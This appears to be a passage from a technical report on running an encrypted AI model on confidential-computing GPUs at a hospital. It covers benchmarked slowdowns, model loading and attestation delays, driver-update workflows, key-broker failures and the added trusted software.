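When a model runs on several GPUs, they have to exchange and combine partial results. Blackwell encrypts this traffic, and one common operation for combining results slowed from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, a drop of 16%, although the paper reports 10%. The GPUs exchange far more data while processing a prompt than while generating a token, so the delay is a larger share of the total time when the answer is short.

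### Loading the model

Weights normally cross the connection between processor and GPU only once, when the server loads the model. Asad and Grunseid measured transfer speeds of 51.6 gigabytes per second without protection, and 3.5 in one test and about 10 in others with it. The company's 140-gigabyte model would therefore take between 14 and 40 seconds to cross instead of about 3. Extra processor cores would not help, because the current software uses only one core at a time to encrypt the traffic for each GPU.

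The loader also has to decrypt the file that the company shipped. In Zhu and colleagues' tests of CryptoTensors, encryption raised the time to load one large tensor from 0.110 to 0.375 seconds with the NumPy library, and from 0.043 to 0.458 seconds with PyTorch. The tensor was about 311 megabytes if it used two bytes per weight. *Breaking the Ice* (2026), a study of how the vLLM server starts, found that loading time grows in proportion to model size, so at the CryptoTensors rates, encryption would add two to three minutes to the example model's loading time.

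A better loader could probably reduce this greatly. Asad and Grunseid report that one processor core can run AES-GCM at nearly 14 gigabytes per second, so the cipher itself should take about ten seconds.

Attestation and key release times are less certain, because Asad and Grunseid did not measure them. NVIDIA's *Sizing and Performance* tells deployers to measure both on their own systems but gives no figures. These delays occur only at start-up, so they matter mainly when the hospital has to restart the server during a working day.

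### The Blackwell benchmark

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, so they have an interest in reporting low overhead, but their method is careful. They ran each test with and without protection on the same server, disks and model files. The server had Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200 GPUs, and the protected runs used a TDX virtual machine with the GPUs in confidential mode.

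| Model and workload | GPUs | Tokens per second, unprotected | Tokens per second, protected | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B on vLLM, 8 requests at once | 1 | 1,772 | 1,179 | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B on unpatched SGLang, 64 requests | 1 | 11,137 | 6,805 | 39% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B on SGLang, 64 requests | 1 | 2,637 | 2,592 | 1.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests, 256-token answers | 8 | 1,701 | 1,456 | 14.4% |
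| MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests, 2,048-token answers | 8 | 2,586 | 2,493 | 3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests, 2,048-token answers | 4 | 2,458 | 2,420 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 16 requests, 32,768-token prompts | 8 | 1,155 | 1,159 | None measurable |

In the two single-GPU tests with SGLang, another program for serving language models, protection slowed Qwen3-8B much more than Nemotron. Nemotron's design prevents the GPU from starting a step during the copy even without protection, so protection had no overlap to remove. The delays that users notice followed the same pattern. For Qwen3-8B, the wait for the first token rose from 259 to 409 milliseconds, and the time per later token rose from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds. For Nemotron, the wait for the first token rose only from 1,421 to 1,454 milliseconds, and the time per later token from 21.81 to 22.17 milliseconds.

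Unpatched software can be even slower. Without CUDA graphs, Qwen3.5-9B lost 48% of its speed. Developers working on the patches reported slowdowns of 40% to 87% for other models under heavy load, according to Asad and Grunseid.

The paper's headline loss of 1% to 3% applies to patched software and long answers. Most of the figures come from single runs, which vary by about two percentage points. For example, two single runs of MiniMax with 2,048-token answers on eight GPUs gave losses of 4.8% and 1.1%. Asad and Grunseid repeated this test five times in each of two sessions and got 3.6% in one session and 2.8% in the other.

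The loss also depends on how the GPUs share the work. When they split MiniMax's attention layers between them, the loss grew from 9% to 14.5% as prompts lengthened from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Qwen3.5-397B ran without this split, and its loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range.

The test most similar to the hospital's case ran a compressed version of Qwen2.5-72B on one GPU with the patched software. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss of speed was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. The company's 140-gigabyte model would also fit on one B200, which has 183 gigabytes of usable memory. Using one GPU would be better for the hospital than spreading the model over eight, because summaries are short answers to long prompts.

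Protection did not increase energy use, and it took up only 700 megabytes of GPU memory. Training slowed more, by 10% to 13% in most tests, but the hospital only needs to run the model.

### NVIDIA's 98% figure

In a 2026 blog post, NVIDIA claimed that its confidential GPUs reach "up to 98%" of unprotected performance. The post's subtitle leaves out "up to", which makes the claim much stronger.

NVIDIA tested Qwen3.5-397B on B300s, a more powerful Blackwell GPU, with Intel TDX and a patched version of SGLang. Each answer had 1,024 tokens, and the server handled between 4 and 256 requests at once. Protection reduced throughput by 2.0% to 7.5% with 1,024-token prompts and by 1.0% to 3.6% with 8,192-token prompts. Across the fourteen settings, protected throughput averaged about 96% of unprotected throughput, and only two settings reached 98%. NVIDIA also lists the wait for the first token among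 its measurements, but the published table omits it.

The two studies agree fairly well, considering that they used different models and GPUs. But both come from groups with a commercial interest, and neither tested answers as short as 300 tokens on NVIDIA's B300.

Reported slowdowns are larger on older GPUs. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on a single H100 at Google Cloud. Protection reduced throughput by 15% for Mistral-7B and 17.5% for Qwen3-30B. (The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the drop by the protected speed.) Wang and colleagues at Mozilla Anonym advise reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity on similar machines. A hospital buying Blackwell GPUs should run its own test with real summaries rather than budget from these figures.

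### What each update changes

The verifier compares the machine's measurements with approved ones, so an ordinary software update can make the machine fail attestation. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* sets out what deployers must do before the broker can release keys again.

| Change | Effect | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware, host software or GPU driver | The evidence may change, and the combination may no longer be supported | Check support and update the reference values |
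| VM image or anything in it | The VM's measurements change | Record and approve the new measurements |
| Model file or its key | The file's hash or the key's identity changes | Register the new version and retire old keys |
| Verifier or key broker | Decisions about releasing keys may change | Test that approved machines pass and others fail |

Even without an update, a machine that nobody has tampered with can fail attestation. Some Hopper GPUs can repair faulty memory themselves, and NVIDIA warns that older drivers reported a failed attestation after such a repair. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes a fault in which one GPU measurement does not match. Restarting from inside the VM does not fix it, so someone has to stop the VM completely and start it again. If false alarms like these are common, staff may start to ignore real alarms.

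### One urgent driver patch

Suppose NVIDIA discovers a serious flaw in its GPU driver. On an ordinary server, the hospital's administrator could install the fix alone. In the protected deployment, the driver is inside the company's VM image, so restoring a safe service takes several parties:

1. NVIDIA releases the fixed driver and signed reference measurements for it. Without matching measurements, attestation fails, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*.
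2. The company looks up the driver in NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*. If the driver needs newer GPU firmware, the hospital has to install that too.
3. The company builds a VM image with the new driver, tests it on a similar server and signs it.
4. The hospital's auditor reviews the change and rebuilds the image to confirm its measurements.
5. Whoever runs the verifier and the broker adds the new values to the release policy.
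6. The company and the hospital try the new image with a harmless test key. The approved VM should receive the key, and a deliberately altered one should not.
7. The hospital shuts down the old VM and starts the new one, which attests, receives the model's key and loads the weights.
8. The company removes the old image from the policy.

The old VM already has its key and can keep running until step 7, but it still has the flaw. If the company considers the flaw too dangerous, the hospital has to shut the old VM down at once, and doctors get no summaries until the new VM is ready. A second server would shorten the gap, because the hospital could start the new VM before stopping the old one.

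Step 8 is easy to forget and conflicts with normal practice. NVIDIA advises keeping the old measurements so that deployers can go back if an update fails. But if the policy still accepts those measurements after a security fix, a hospital that wanted the weights could start the old image, obtain the key and exploit the flaw. The company should therefore keep the old values on record but remove them from the active policy, even though this makes a failed update harder to reverse. Firmware updates can be even harder to reverse. NVIDIA does not support returning its multi-GPU Hopper systems to version 1.7.1 or earlier once they have version 1.8.0.

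### When the key does not arrive

A broker failure does no harm while the VM keeps running and its permission remains valid, but if the hospital restarts the server while the broker is down, the model stays encrypted. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires this behaviour, because a broker that released keys without checking would defeat its purpose.

A backup broker would help, but it needs the same key and policy, and it gives an attacker another target. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* notes that the general release of its container design does not cover backup arrangements for the broker, so deployers have to make their own.

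Expired certificates or out-of-date revocation lists also stop the release of keys until someone fetches new certificates or lists. A revoked GPU certificate is more serious, and NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that users stop using the affected device or software and get a replacement.

NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* describes an emergency procedure that the hospital's staff can use to restore service. They can restart or replace the VM, but they don't get any keys or access to its contents. If they change a measured component, the broker withholds the key until someone has reviewed and approved the new measurement. At night, the hospital might have to wait for an engineer at the company.

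### Finding faults without seeing the data

An engineer would normally investigate a slow server by logging in, attaching a debugger and recording how long each kernel takes. In the protected deployment, the VM blocks remote login. NVIDIA (2025) also warns in its operations guide that the GPU's usual timers are inaccurate in confidential mode, and Asad and Grunseid found that they could give negative durations. Nsight Systems, NVIDIA's profiling tool, still ran in their tests but could not trace work on the GPU.

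Engineers can still see temperatures, error codes, memory use and overall speed. These are usually enough to show that a GPU has failed, but not why the model wrote a bad summary for one patient. To investigate a bad summary, the hospital could reproduce the problem with an invented record and send that record to the company, which can run the same image on its own unprotected server. A fault that appears only in confidential mode would be much harder to find.

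Protected deployment also limits how the hospital can use its GPUs. NVIDIA's confidential mode does not support dividing one GPU between several VMs. In the container design, every GPU in the server has to be in confidential mode, so the hospital could not use a spare GPU in that server for unprotected work.

### The operator can always switch it off

NVIDIA states that confidential computing does not guarantee availability. The hospital can unplug the server, stop the VM or give it no processor time. None of this exposes the weights, and the hospital has little reason to interrupt its own service. If a hosting company runs the server, the hospital depends on its contract with that company and on a second server elsewhere to keep the model available. If both servers share one key broker, both can fail to restart when the broker is unavailable.

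### More software to trust

Protection removes the host's operating system and administrators from the trusted computing base but adds other components to it. In NVIDIA's container design, one program in the VM collects attestation evidence, another receives secrets and decrypts files, and a third starts containers and enforces limits on what the host may do. The verifier and the key broker run outside the VM. A serious flaw in any of these could expose the key or the weights. Other added programs only prepare the host and assign GPUs, so a failure in one of them should stop the service without revealing anything.

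The new components are smaller than a whole operating system, and the company can check and approve them, which it can't do with a host that the hospital controls. But the hospital still supplies some settings when it starts a container, and NVIDIA warns that these are untrusted unless they arrive through the protected channel for secrets. For example, if the serving program let an ordinary setting turn on detailed logging, an administrator could make the approved program log prompts.

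The patches that make confidential GPUs fast run inside the VM, where they can access unencrypted data. Asad and Grunseid report that these patches are not yet standard in commonly installed serving programs. The company therefore has to choose between a slower standard release and a faster version that fewer people have reviewed.
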